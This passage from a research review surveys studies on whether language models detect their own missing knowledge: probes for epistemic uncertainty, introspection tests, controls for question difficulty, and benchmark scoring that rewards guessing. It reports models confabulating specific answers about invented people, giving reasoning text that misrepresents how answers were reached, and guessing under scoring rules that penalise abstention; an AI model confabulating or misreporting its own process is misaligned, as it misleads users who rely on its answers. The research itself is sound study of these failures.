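The researchers could not label every word of ordinary text by hand, so they used a larger model as a stand-in for better knowledge. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of a model's next-token probabilities. They labelled LLaMA 7B's uncertainty about a token epistemic if a larger LLaMA model was nearly certain, and aleatoric if the larger model was also uncertain. In a passage about Robert Oppenheimer's doctorate, for example, the smaller model was uncertain whether the first name of his supervisor, Max Born,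 was "Max", "Arnold" or "Albert".

They then trained probes to predict these labels from the smaller model's hidden states. To keep the probes from just measuring the smaller model's uncertainty, they compared only tokens for which that model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits. They also balanced the preceding tokens, because entropy tends to be high after some tokens, such as full stops.

When LLaMA 30B supplied the labels, a linear probe trained only on Wikipedia had an AUROC of 0.94 on new Wikipedia articles, compared with 0.54 for the smaller model's entropy. The same probe scored 0.88 on Stack Exchange posts, 0.82 on computer code and 0.79 on European Parliament proceedings in several languages. These tests left out borderline tokens. Including them lowered accuracy for the pairing with LLaMA 65B from about 85% to about 75%. The probes still miss too much epistemic uncertainty in ordinary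 text for practical use.

The labels don't quite match the distinction between derivable and arbitrary facts. If neither model has stored a person's birthday, both are uncertain, so the method labels the uncertainty aleatoric even though only one date is right. The test articles date from after the models' training, so many of the arbitrary facts in them were new to both models. A high AUROC therefore shows that the smaller model's hidden states indicate what a better model could fill in, not that they mark an arbitrary fact as missing.

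### Giving the model a hint

Ahdritz and colleagues also devised a method that needs no probe and uses the larger model only to check the results. It assumes that a model should rely on a hint more when a question has a single answer. For example, a model might complete "Vänern is the largest lake in" with Sweden at 40%, Norway at 40% and Europe at 20%. The researchers use each completed sentence as a hint, placing it before the original prompt with a marker between them that signals a new document, and run the model again. If the model now gives 90% to the country in the hint, its entropy has dropped sharply. The score is the lowest entropy after any of the hints, and a low score suggests epistemic uncertainty.

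For LLaMA 7B, this score had an AUROC of 0.68–0.71, compared with 0.52–0.56 for the original entropy. The AUROC was lower for LLaMA 30B, at 0.61, and the score failed for the Pythia models, which seem to repeat hints regardless of the question. Without the marker between documents, the AUROC for LLaMA 7B fell to 0.56.

One experiment used invented questions with random yes-or-no answers. For one type, the answer stayed the same whenever the question appeared, so a model could memorize it. For the other, the researchers drew a new answer each time. A small transformer gave yes and no a probability of about 50% each, both for the random type and for memorizable questions it had not learned. After a hint, it changed its prediction only for the memorizable type, even if the hint was wrong. The model thus treated a fixed answer it had not learned differently from a random one, though a digit at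 the start of each question identified its type.

A response to a hint shows that the difference affects what the model does, which a probe result does not show. With real text, however, the model may be responding only to the form of the sentence. It could register that "was born on" calls for one fixed date without registering whether it has stored that date.

### Memory questions and reasoning questions

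*The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares questions that call for recall with questions that call for reasoning. The researchers averaged a model's hidden states at the end of each kind of question and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. Position along this direction separated the two kinds of question in four families of models. It also rose with the amount of reasoning that GPT-4o judged a question to need (rank correlation 0.84 in Llama 3 8B and 0.75 in Mistral 7B).

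The labels describe the question, not how the model answered it, and a model can recall the answer to a reasoning question. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), models that could complete more riddles almost word for word also solved more of them, with a correlation of 0.88 across nine models. Models don't handle even grammar purely by rules. *Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026) found that changing how a model handles a German article in one combination of gender and case often affects other combinations that use the same article. A model that worked only from the rules for gender and case should keep those combinations separate.

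A probe can also identify the type of question from its wording. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) repeated the comparison on 400 questions with Qwen3-0.6B, using mathematics problems for reasoning and trivia for recall. A single direction separated them with an AUROC of 1.00, but a classifier that used only the words in the questions reached 0.99. The direction also changed when the model was trained further on mathematics. The new best direction still separated the questions perfectly, but its cosine similarity with the original was only about 0.45.

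Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They studied three types of reasoning, each from a different dataset. A probe on Qwen3-14B identified the type with 100% accuracy, and another identified the dataset equally well. After the researchers removed everything in the hidden states that the dataset and two features of format could predict, accuracy fell to chance. They conclude that the probe had detected format. But each type came from only one dataset, so removing the information about the dataset necessarily removed the information about the type. Their data therefore can't show which of the two the probe used. Finding out would require examples of every type of reasoning in every format.

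### Detectable differences and used differences

Even a clear internal signal may have no effect on the model's answers. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model with 0.6 billion weights that answers YES to every question in a test and so gets exactly half of them right. Researchers can still read the correct answer from inside the model, but its preference for YES is too strong for that signal to reverse.

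Researchers may be able to read a difference from a network even if the model doesn't use it. To test whether the model uses it, they have to change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Hong and colleagues did this by shifting hidden states towards the reasoning side for reasoning questions and towards the memory side for memory questions. In Gemma 2 9B, accuracy on one set of exam questions rose from 29.2% to 44.7% for reasoning questions and from 37.5% to 50.1% for memory questions. On PopQA, a purer test of recall, the four models tested gained only 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points.

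These gains are evidence that the direction affects answers, but other shifts might help too. Hong and colleagues selected 184 questions that Llama 3 8B had answered wrongly and whose hidden states lay on the unexpected side of the boundary. Shifting those states to the expected side raised accuracy from zero to 21%. Some improvement is likely whenever a test includes only wrong answers. With ten options, replacing each wrong answer with another at random would correct about 11%. In a separate experiment, Sahoo and colleagues compared their chosen directions with random ones. The chosen directions restored 40.0% of correct answers and the random ones 31.7%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

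Stronger evidence comes from removing weights. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) split some of the weights of OLMo-2 7B into components and estimated how sensitive the training loss was to changes in each one. Averaged over many texts, the loss is much more sensitive to components the model uses for many texts than to those it uses for only a few. They removed the components that affected the loss least from three layers and measured how much of its original accuracy the model kept.

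| Task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Facts from a text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

Recall and logical reasoning evidently depend on different weights to some extent. The edit also reduced accuracy more on rarer kinds of fact. Accuracy at naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy at naming countries' largest cities hardly changed. But the weights aren't divided between arbitrary and derivable facts, because the edit damaged arithmetic, which follows rules, more than it damaged recall. In one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The model may have memorized sums, or its arithmetic may depend on weights used for little else.

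A network can use different weights for different answers without computing anything that records which weights it used. The experiment shows that the routes differ, but not that the model has a signal indicating which route it took.

### Asking the model

A model's statement that it guessed would be useful if it reflected what happened inside the network, but models rarely volunteer one. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, and hedging separated wrong from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. When a question didn't specify whom or what it was about and models answered anyway, only 5.7% of the answers stated the interpretation they assumed or mentioned the missing context.

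A model can correctly report how it got an answer without introspecting. It could learn that questions about obscure people's birthdays usually lead to guesses, and report a guess whenever it gets such a question. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) therefore sets two conditions for introspection. The report must depend on internal information that can't be inferred from the question alone, and it must come from a representation of the model's own processing, such as one that marks an answer as a guess.

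Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment closely related to recall. In it, models received prompts that contradicted a stored fact, for instance by claiming that Rome is the capital of France. The models had to use examples to predict how strongly their own hidden states favoured the stored fact. Llama 3 70B chose the right one of three levels 46% of the time, and Gemma 3 27B 48%. Singh and colleagues then trained probes on just two names from each example, such as "France" and "Rome", using the numbers that represent them before the first layer. These probes scored 50% for Llama and 57% for Gemma. The models' success therefore didn't require access to their own later processing.

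*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) concludes, more favourably, that leading models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they tend to behave. That could help a model predict its own answer, but Singh and colleagues point out that a model could do this by running through the task internally, without representing how it got the answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can describe some internal states accurately, though not consistently, and can misdescribe how they do calculations.

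*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) requires that changing the internal property also change the report. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) looks instead for internal structure that the decision and the report share. Researchers could, for example, disable a model's recall of Lindgren's birthplace while leaving intact its ability to guess from her name. The model would still answer "Sweden", but a grounded report would change from "recalled" to "guessed".

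A model's written reasoning is also an unreliable record of how it reached an answer. Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without reasoning, it wrongly answered 2019. With reasoning, it correctly answered 2018, but its text only restated the question and planned a search. The model also answered 2018 with meaningless filler of similar length, but not with much shorter filler. It probably just needed more computation to recall the date, though a reader might think it had worked the date out.

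### An experiment with two factors

To settle the matter, researchers would have to take a single relation and independently vary whether a fact follows from a pattern and how often the training text states it. They could invent several thousand people and give each a home town. In half of the families, the surname would usually determine the town. In the rest, each person's town would be random. Within each family, the training text would state some people's towns many times, some once and some never. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) offers a template for such material, with realistic documents about invented events and accompanying questions. The Rules-and-Facts model of Farné and colleagues already mixes a rule with random labels, but its inputs are lists of numbers.

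Researchers would have to make every name appear equally often, using other documents to make up the difference, so that familiarity would not indicate whether the text had stated the town. They would also train several copies of the model and swap the names between groups, so that spelling would not indicate it either. The possible signals would then lead to different results, provided that the model had stored the towns in the text.

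| Signal | Pattern, town stated | Pattern, town omitted | No pattern, town stated | No pattern, town omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar name | High | High | High | High |
| Confident answer | High | High | High | Low |
| Town follows from the surname | High | High | Low | Low |
| Town recalled | High | Low | High | Low |

The most informative comparison is between two people who share a surname and a town, when the text states the town of only one. The model should answer correctly for both, and researchers could select pairs for which it is equally confident. If a probe could still tell the two apart, it would be detecting recall. This is the same as the Astrid Lindgren case, except that the researchers control how the model reaches its answer.

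A failure would be harder to interpret, because a model may not store a town that it can infer from the surname. A tenth of the people in the patterned families should therefore have towns that break the pattern. The model must have stored the town if it answers correctly for these exceptions, and has relied on the surname if it gives the usual family town.

Researchers would then test the same probe, without refitting it, on new relations such as employers and schools, with different wording and patterns. A probe that had only learned something specific to surnames and towns should fail on these. To find out whether the model uses the signal, they would shift its hidden states along the probe's direction and compare the effect with random shifts of the same size. If it does, the shift should change how far the model relies on the surname, or whether it reports having guessed.

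Wang and colleagues' experiment with invented people and predictive surnames came close to this design. But within each model the surname pattern was equally strong for every person, and the researchers tested whether detectors could find false answers, not whether they could tell a recalled answer from a correct guess.

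## Does the signal reflect the model's own memory or the obscurity of the question?

Language models rarely store the birthdays of obscure people, so a probe can predict most failures on such questions by detecting that the person is obscure, without measuring what a particular model has stored. Suppose two models have each stored the birthdays of 50 out of 1,000 obscure people, but not the same 50. A probe that always predicts "unknown" is right 95% of the time for both models, yet it never identifies a birthday that either has stored. A probe that measured a model's own memory would give different predictions for the two models on the birthdays that only one of them has stored.

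### Training a model to predict its own success

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) raised this problem in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an early study of whether models can predict their own success. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question from models with up to 52 billion weights. They then added an extra output to each model and fine-tuned the model to predict, from the question alone, what share of its answers would be correct. They call this prediction P(IK), for the probability that "I know". On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.86. Without further training, its AUROC was 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.62 on mathematical word problems.

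P(IK) also changed with the prompt. The largest model's P(IK) was 18% when it was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer. But the article would make the question easier for any model, so the change doesn't show whether P(IK) measures memory or difficulty.

For a better test, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-weight models of the same design. Model A trained on four copies of a high-quality dataset, and model B trained on one copy mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. In the trivia test, A correctly answered 650 questions that B got wrong, and B correctly answered 826 that A got wrong.

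| | Questions only A answered correctly | Questions only B answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| A's average P(IK) | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| B's average P(IK) | 40.9% | 47.7% |

General difficulty can't explain both rows, because the first set of questions would have to be both easier and harder than the second. P(IK) therefore contains some information about the particular model, though the differences are only 5.5 and 6.8 percentage points.

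In a second experiment, Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the other's record of right and wrong answers. Model B predicted A's successes as well as A did, with an AUROC of 0.863 for both. Model A predicted B's successes slightly less well than B did (0.846 against 0.872). A different model could therefore predict a model's successes nearly as well as the model itself could. However, the two models shared some training data, so they may have stored many of the same facts.

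### Two studies from 2024

Two later studies treated accurate probes as evidence of self-awareness. Liang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Trust Your Feelings*, trained probes to separate questions a model consistently answered correctly from ones it consistently got wrong. The best probes were more than 85% accurate for most of the five models. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, used Llama 2 7B's internal states before it responded to predict whether it would hallucinate, with an average accuracy of 84% across 15 kinds of task. Neither study tested a classifier that used only the text of the question.

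Ji and colleagues tried predicting Llama 2's hallucinations from Mistral 7B's hidden states instead of Llama 2's own. Accuracy fell from 82.6% to 81.0% on question answering and from 89.0% to 85.4% on summarization. They concluded that a model's own states are the best predictor. Since the drops were small, most of the accuracy seems to have come from information that Mistral's states also contained.

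### How much the wording gives away

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well the question alone predicts whether Llama 3 8B will answer correctly. They trained a classifier on the output of a text encoder with 22.7 million weights, far too few to store much general knowledge. The classifier had no access to Llama's hidden states, yet its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

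The classifier could use several shortcuts. Models do better in some subjects than in others, and a guess at a yes-or-no question is often right. Some answer keys are incomplete. One lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so a model that gives another of his fields is marked wrong, and a classifier can learn which kinds of question tend to have incomplete keys.

On the ParaRel dataset, the classifier given only the question had an AUROC of 0.83, and a probe on Llama's hidden states had 0.89. When Seo and colleagues trained and tested on different subject areas, the figures fell to 0.58 and 0.70, but the probe's lead grew from 0.06 to about 0.13. On this harder test, a simple score based on Llama's probabilities for the first token of its answer did better than the probe, at 0.73, when the prompt asked for a one-word answer.

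Seo and colleagues measure self-awareness by how much the probe outperforms the question-only classifier. This may overstate self-awareness, because the classifier's small encoder has little information about who is famous, while the hidden states of any large model probably reflect it. Some of the probe's advantage could therefore come from the subject's fame, which predicts success for most models.

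*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) used stricter baselines. Its 784 questions include obscure ones whose answers probably appeared in the training text. The baseline with the most information used the question's features, its topic and a label for its expected difficulty. For Qwen3-1.7B, a probe predicted correct answers only 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the strongest baseline, and among the obscure questions it was 2.5 points less accurate. Both differences are within the variation between test splits. The probe's lead was clearer, at 7.4 points, when predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer.

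On two larger sets of questions, Llama 3.2 3B's probe beat the baselines by 25 points (PopQA) and 21 points (TriviaQA), while Qwen's led by only 4 points on PopQA. Kazei suggests that post-training explains the difference, because Meta trained the Llama 3 models to refuse questions they had answered confidently and wrongly. Size doesn't explain it, since a Qwen model larger than the Llama model led by only 6 points. But Kazei did not test whether another model's hidden states could predict equally well which questions Llama answers correctly, so Llama's 25-point lead could still come partly from information about which subjects are famous.

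Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question holds difficulty constant. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that, across different questions, features of the question predicted success about as well as hidden states did, but that hidden states still differed between right and wrong answers to the same question. Both answers start from the same prompt, and therefore the same hidden state, so this difference must arise after the model starts writing. It can't show that the hidden state reflected a missing fact beforehand. Probes applied to an answer also need to be compared with a baseline that uses its wording. In one comparison in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, a classifier using ten surface features of the answer matched or beat probes when tested on new material.

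### Do different models lack the same facts?

If models mostly lack the same facts, a question's general difficulty will be a good predictor of what each model doesn't know. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, measured how much models' gaps overlap, using 791,060 facts about Arab culture from Arabic Wikipedia. They asked five models with 8 billion to 120 billion weights about each fact in Arabic and English, and sampled eight answers per question from each model. They counted a fact as known if at least 75% of the answers were right, and as unknown if fewer than 25% were. Depending on the model and language, 67–93% of the facts were unknown.

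The overlap between two models' sets is the number of facts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For models from different families, the overlap was 0.75–0.91 for unknown facts and 0.16–0.61 for known ones, hence the paper's title. But large sets overlap more by chance. If two models each lack a share *u* of the facts, independently of each other, the expected overlap is

*u*²/(2*u* − *u*²) = *u*/(2 − *u*).

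For *u* = 0.83, the formula gives an overlap of 0.71 for the facts each model doesn't know and 0.09 for the 17% it does know. Two unrelated models would therefore also seem to share much more of what they don't know than of what they know.

The table compares two unrelated models with two that agree more often. Each model lacks 83% of the facts, and for simplicity no fact is partly known.

| | Unrelated models | Models that agree more often |
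|---|---|---|
| Both lack the fact | 68.9% | 73.8% |
| Both know the fact | 2.9% | 7.8% |
| Overlap of unknown facts | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Overlap of known facts | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Chance that B lacks a fact that A lacks | 83% | 89% |
| Chance that B knows a fact that A knows | 17% | 46% |

In the right-hand column, both overlaps follow from the share of facts on which the models agree. Learning that A knows a fact nearly triples the chance that B knows it, but learning that A lacks a fact raises the chance that B lacks it by only six percentage points.

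The real models follow this pattern. Aijaz and colleagues report that, for questions in Arabic, the models' overlap in known facts exceeded chance by more than their overlap in unknown facts did. The overlap was 5–12 times its chance value for known facts and 1.1–1.6 times for unknown facts.

Differences in how much models know also reduce the overlap. Gemma-4-12B knew 6.5% of the facts in Arabic and Gemma-4-31B knew 12.9%, so their overlap could not exceed 0.50 even if the larger model knew everything the smaller one did. At the measured overlap of 0.40, the larger model knew about 85% of what the smaller one knew. Models from different families probably differ more than these two. Random variation in the answers explains little of the difference, since the sets of facts Gemma-4-12B knew had an overlap of 0.87 when it was asked the same questions twice.

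Aijaz and colleagues also used one model's list of unknown facts to predict which facts another model lacks. The prediction was right for 76–99% of the listed facts, but much of that accuracy comes from how many facts are unknown. Predicting "unknown" every time would have been only 4–22 percentage points less accurate. If 75% of facts are unknown to a model, for example, a gain of 15 points would reduce the share of wrong predictions from 25% to 10%. This useful gain requires no access to the second model, so it measures how much an outsider can learn about a model's gaps. A probe has to beat it to provide evidence of self-knowledge.

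Aijaz and colleagues' probes separated facts the model knew from those it never got right, with AUROCs of 0.89–0.95 for three models. Question length gave an AUROC of at most 0.58, and the subject's popularity at most 0.60. But they didn't test the full wording of the question or probes trained on another model's hidden states. Since the sets of facts that different models know overlap far more than expected by chance, another model's hidden states might have done nearly as well.

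### Replacing the model's hidden states with another's

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, made this comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. To predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, they trained one probe on that model's hidden states and others on the hidden states of different models given the same question.

On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states gave no consistent advantage over another model's. Gemma's had a small lead on factual questions, but they were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other models' answers, so they may represent the questions better.

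On about 80% of the factual questions, any two models were either both right or both wrong. An outside probe can therefore do well by detecting whether the model it reads will succeed. Ashuach and colleagues removed this advantage by testing the same probes only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't. On these, a model's own probe beat the outside probes in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but it had no such advantage in mathematics. The lead on factual questions was close to zero in the early layers and became reliable from about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network, which fits the idea that it comes from recalling facts.

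The effect is small. When Ashuach and colleagues added a model with 32 billion weights to the comparison, the lead in AUROC for the three original models was 0.015–0.034, averaged over layers. Their figures imply that the models' own probes had an AUROC of only about 0.50–0.57 on these questions, which is little or no better than guessing. The questions are difficult cases, because models tend to disagree on questions that they answer correctly only some of the time.

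The test also puts the outside probes at a disadvantage. Each has learned that when its source model is likely to succeed, the other model usually is too, but on these questions the opposite is true. A lead over them therefore shows that at least one of the two models contains information about its own success that the other lacks, but it doesn't show how much of this information each contains.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned whole models instead of probes and found that a model had no advantage in predicting its own correctness. Given only an exam question, Llama 3 70B predicted with 77.6% accuracy whether it would answer correctly, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether Llama would. This is weak evidence, because Llama answered 78.3% of such questions correctly, so always predicting success would have worked about as well.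 When the predictors also had Llama's answer, Qwen did better than Llama, probably because it knew more of the right answers.

In another experiment, Xiao and colleagues trained a smaller model to judge the answers of Llama 3.1 8B. The trained model had an AUROC of 0.86 after training on Llama's record alone and 0.89 after training on the records of eight models, with the same number of examples for each predicted model. Much of what it learned evidently applied to models in general.

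Some probes work on another model without retraining. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, described each hidden state by its distance from the hidden states of a few hundred shared examples, which makes states from different models comparable. On exam questions with two options, a probe for the correct option had an AUROC of 0.96 on its original model and the same average on other models. That probe detects which option is right, not whether a model knows the answer. But transferred probes could also predict whether a model's solution to a mathematics problem would be correct, which suggests that some signals of success have a similar form in different models.

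### Access that an outsider lacks

Philosophers say that people have privileged access to their own minds if they can learn things about their minds that an observer can't. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) turns this into a test for language models. To pass, a model must report its own internal state more accurately than another model that is given the same prompt and output.

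Experiments on how well models predict their own behaviour have given mixed results. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models a record of their past behaviour and asked them to predict how they would act. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with what they did, while Claude Sonnet 4's predictions of their behaviour from the same records had a correlation of 0.28. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) trained models to predict their own behaviour and that of others, and found that they were not consistently better at predicting their own.

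*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports the opposite for explanations. When two models from different families gave the same answer, a model's own explanation helped predict its other answers more than the other model's explanation did, even when the other model was stronger. But these experiments are about how models behave, and a model could predict its own choices well without detecting which birthdays it has stored.

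### Which studies have the right controls?

To count as self-knowledge, a signal should predict whether the model's answers are right more accurately than a classifier given the question's wording, its topic and the fame of its subject. It should also outperform a probe on another capable model, trained on the same record of right and wrong answers. The comparison should include questions that only one of the two models answers correctly, since on other questions the second model's success is a good substitute for the first's. Testing on new topics guards against shortcuts that work only in one dataset.

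The table summarizes the three comparisons that bear most directly on general difficulty.

| Study | Better than the question alone? | Better than another model? | Tested where models differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | Not tested | Slightly, for one of two models | Yes, with a small difference |
| Liang and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | No |
| Ji and colleagues | Not tested | Yes, by 2–4 points | No |
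| Seo and colleagues | Yes | Not tested | No |
| Xiao and colleagues | Not tested | No | No |
| Ashuach and colleagues | Slightly, on factual questions | Not consistently | Yes, with a small lead on facts |
| Kazei | By a wide margin only for Llama 3.2 3B | Not tested | No |
| Aijaz and colleagues | Tested only against length and popularity | Not tested | No |

Ashuach and colleagues come closest to meeting these conditions, followed by Kadavath and colleagues. Both found a small signal specific to the model, but their trivia questions don't separate arbitrary facts from guessable ones.

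A more direct control keeps the question the same and changes what the model has stored. Gottesman and Geva's probe for names, KEEN, passed such a test, since its score for a subject rose after they trained the model on text about that subject. But the extra text made the name more familiar as well as supplying facts. Swapping facts between copies of a model, as in the proposed experiment with invented home towns, would separate these two effects. Both copies would train on the same obituaries, but each would have the dates of birth removed from a different half. If each copy's probe gave higher scores to the people whose dates were included in that copy's training text, neither fame nor the wording of the question could explain the difference.

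## Do models act on what they register about their own ignorance?

A signal that a fact is missing helps a user only if it changes the model's answer. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. Since the dates all differed, the model had probably spread its probability over many, but it never declined to answer.

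### Specific answers about people who do not exist

A speaker who doesn't know exactly where someone was born may still be able to give a vaguer but true answer, such as "somewhere in Australia", instead of naming a false birthplace or saying "I don't know". The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that cooperative speakers give as much information as the conversation requires but assert only what they know. When these two norms conflict, a speaker can retreat to a more general claim. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) tested whether language models do this in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*.

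The study used about 4,500 facts covering eight relations, such as a person's birthplace or a company's headquarters. For each fact, another language model invented similar-sounding names for the subject and wrote ten vague alternatives to the answer. For the Australian cyclist Allan Peiper, who was born in Victoria, the alternatives included "his hometown" and "a region in his country".

The researchers tested the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion weights and were trained only on the Pile. The Pile is public, so they could check how often each name appeared in it. The median real name in a sample appeared between 112 and 1,989 times, depending on the relation, and the median invented name appeared no more than twice.

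A probe at the last token of the name separated real from invented subjects with an AUROC above 0.9 in models with more than 2 billion parameters, and it worked best just before the middle of the network. Another probe, at the last token before the answer, predicted whether the model would answer specifically or vaguely. It was no better than chance in the early layers but became accurate in later ones, where it was more accurate in the 12-billion-parameter model than in the 1.4-billion-parameter one.

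The models did not combine the two kinds of information. They overwhelmingly gave specific answers, whether the subject was real or invented. An invented person has no birthplace, for example, so almost any specific answer about such a person is a confabulation.

To rule out the possibility that a model's first word locks it into a specific answer, Srinivas and colleagues gave the models complete answers and compared their surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns. Small models gave the vague, true answers a higher probability than the specific, false ones, but large models did the reverse. The large models therefore had both the clearer signal of unfamiliarity and the stronger bias towards specific answers. More context about the subject strengthened the bias further.

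These results fit the pretraining objective, since Pythia models are base models trained to predict text, and people rarely write "was born in his hometown". Srinivas and colleagues suggest that small models prefer vague answers because they store rare names poorly, which leaves phrases made of common words relatively more probable. This preference may therefore not be a sign of caution either. The first probe's AUROC may partly reflect differences in spelling between invented and real names.

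The experiments on Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed that post-training can connect a model's familiarity with a subject to whether it refuses to answer. How often a finished chatbot declines therefore depends partly on what its developers reward.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such a rule, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being right and so has an expected score above zero. If a model guesses at 36,500 birthdays it has never stored, it will gain about 100 points, output about 36,400 false dates, and rank above a model that abstains.

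Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth is WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a reply that doesn't help solve the problem, but 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so a confabulation could score higher than "I don't know". Giving a model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

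A penalty for wrong answers makes guessing worthwhile only above a certain confidence. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, an answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than 75%. An answer with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2.

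| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed | Average score at 80% confidence | Average score for a blind guess at a birthday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0% | 0.8 | 0.003 |
| 1 | Above 50% | 0.6 | −0.995 |
| 3 | Above 75% | 0.2 | −2.99 |
| 9 | Above 90% | −1.0 | −8.97 |

A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 75% credit for abstaining. A correct answer then scores 1, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3.

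Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT used negative marking long before Kalai and colleagues proposed it for language models. Their main addition is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, which they call an open rubric. If the test hides the penalty, no model can do well under both small and large penalties unless it is always right, because the best policy for a small penalty fails under a large one. If the test states the penalty, one model can be best at every penalty by answering whenever its chance of being right exceeds the threshold which that penalty sets. They call this behavioural calibration. Researchers can check for it by comparing the rates of right and wrong answers at different penalties, without asking the model to state its confidence.

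### Four models told the cost of a mistake

Kalai and colleagues tried this in February 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA, first without mentioning any scoring rule. They also tested a simple way to reduce errors. The model answers twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, the program gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains.

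The table gives the results without a stated rule. The published scores include accuracy and accuracy minus the error rate, so subtracting the second from the first gives the error rate to within about a percentage point.

| Model | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, with consistency check | Wrong, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
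| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the first three models' errors and one-third of Claude's. It also removed some right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four.

The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The check now improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of 0, where abstaining is pointless, the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead.

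Even without the check, stating the rule changed the models' behaviour. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. With one exception, the models abstained more often each time the required confidence rose.

The models did not abstain often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them with a score of zero. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. A model that answered only when its chance of being right exceeded the threshold would, on average, be right more often than that.

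Such overconfidence could arise because a model has no information about which answers are doubtful, or because it has the information and doesn't use it. Checking two answers from the same model against each other adds no outside facts, yet it identified many errors that the model had given when it answered only once. This suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right. The check can't catch an error that the model repeats, so the remaining errors may include many that come from strong but false associations.

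The experiment shows that ordinary scoring would discourage a developer from adopting this method, but not that leaderboards caused the models' overconfidence. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, also blames scoring, arguing that grading without penalties for wrong answers encourages models and their developers to attempt every question. Neither source compares otherwise similar models whose developers used different scores to choose between versions. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use, because people seldom tell a chatbot how confident it should be.

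### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a set of difficult factual questions. The original version, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. The current version has 3,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company calls its main measure of guessing the "hallucination rate":

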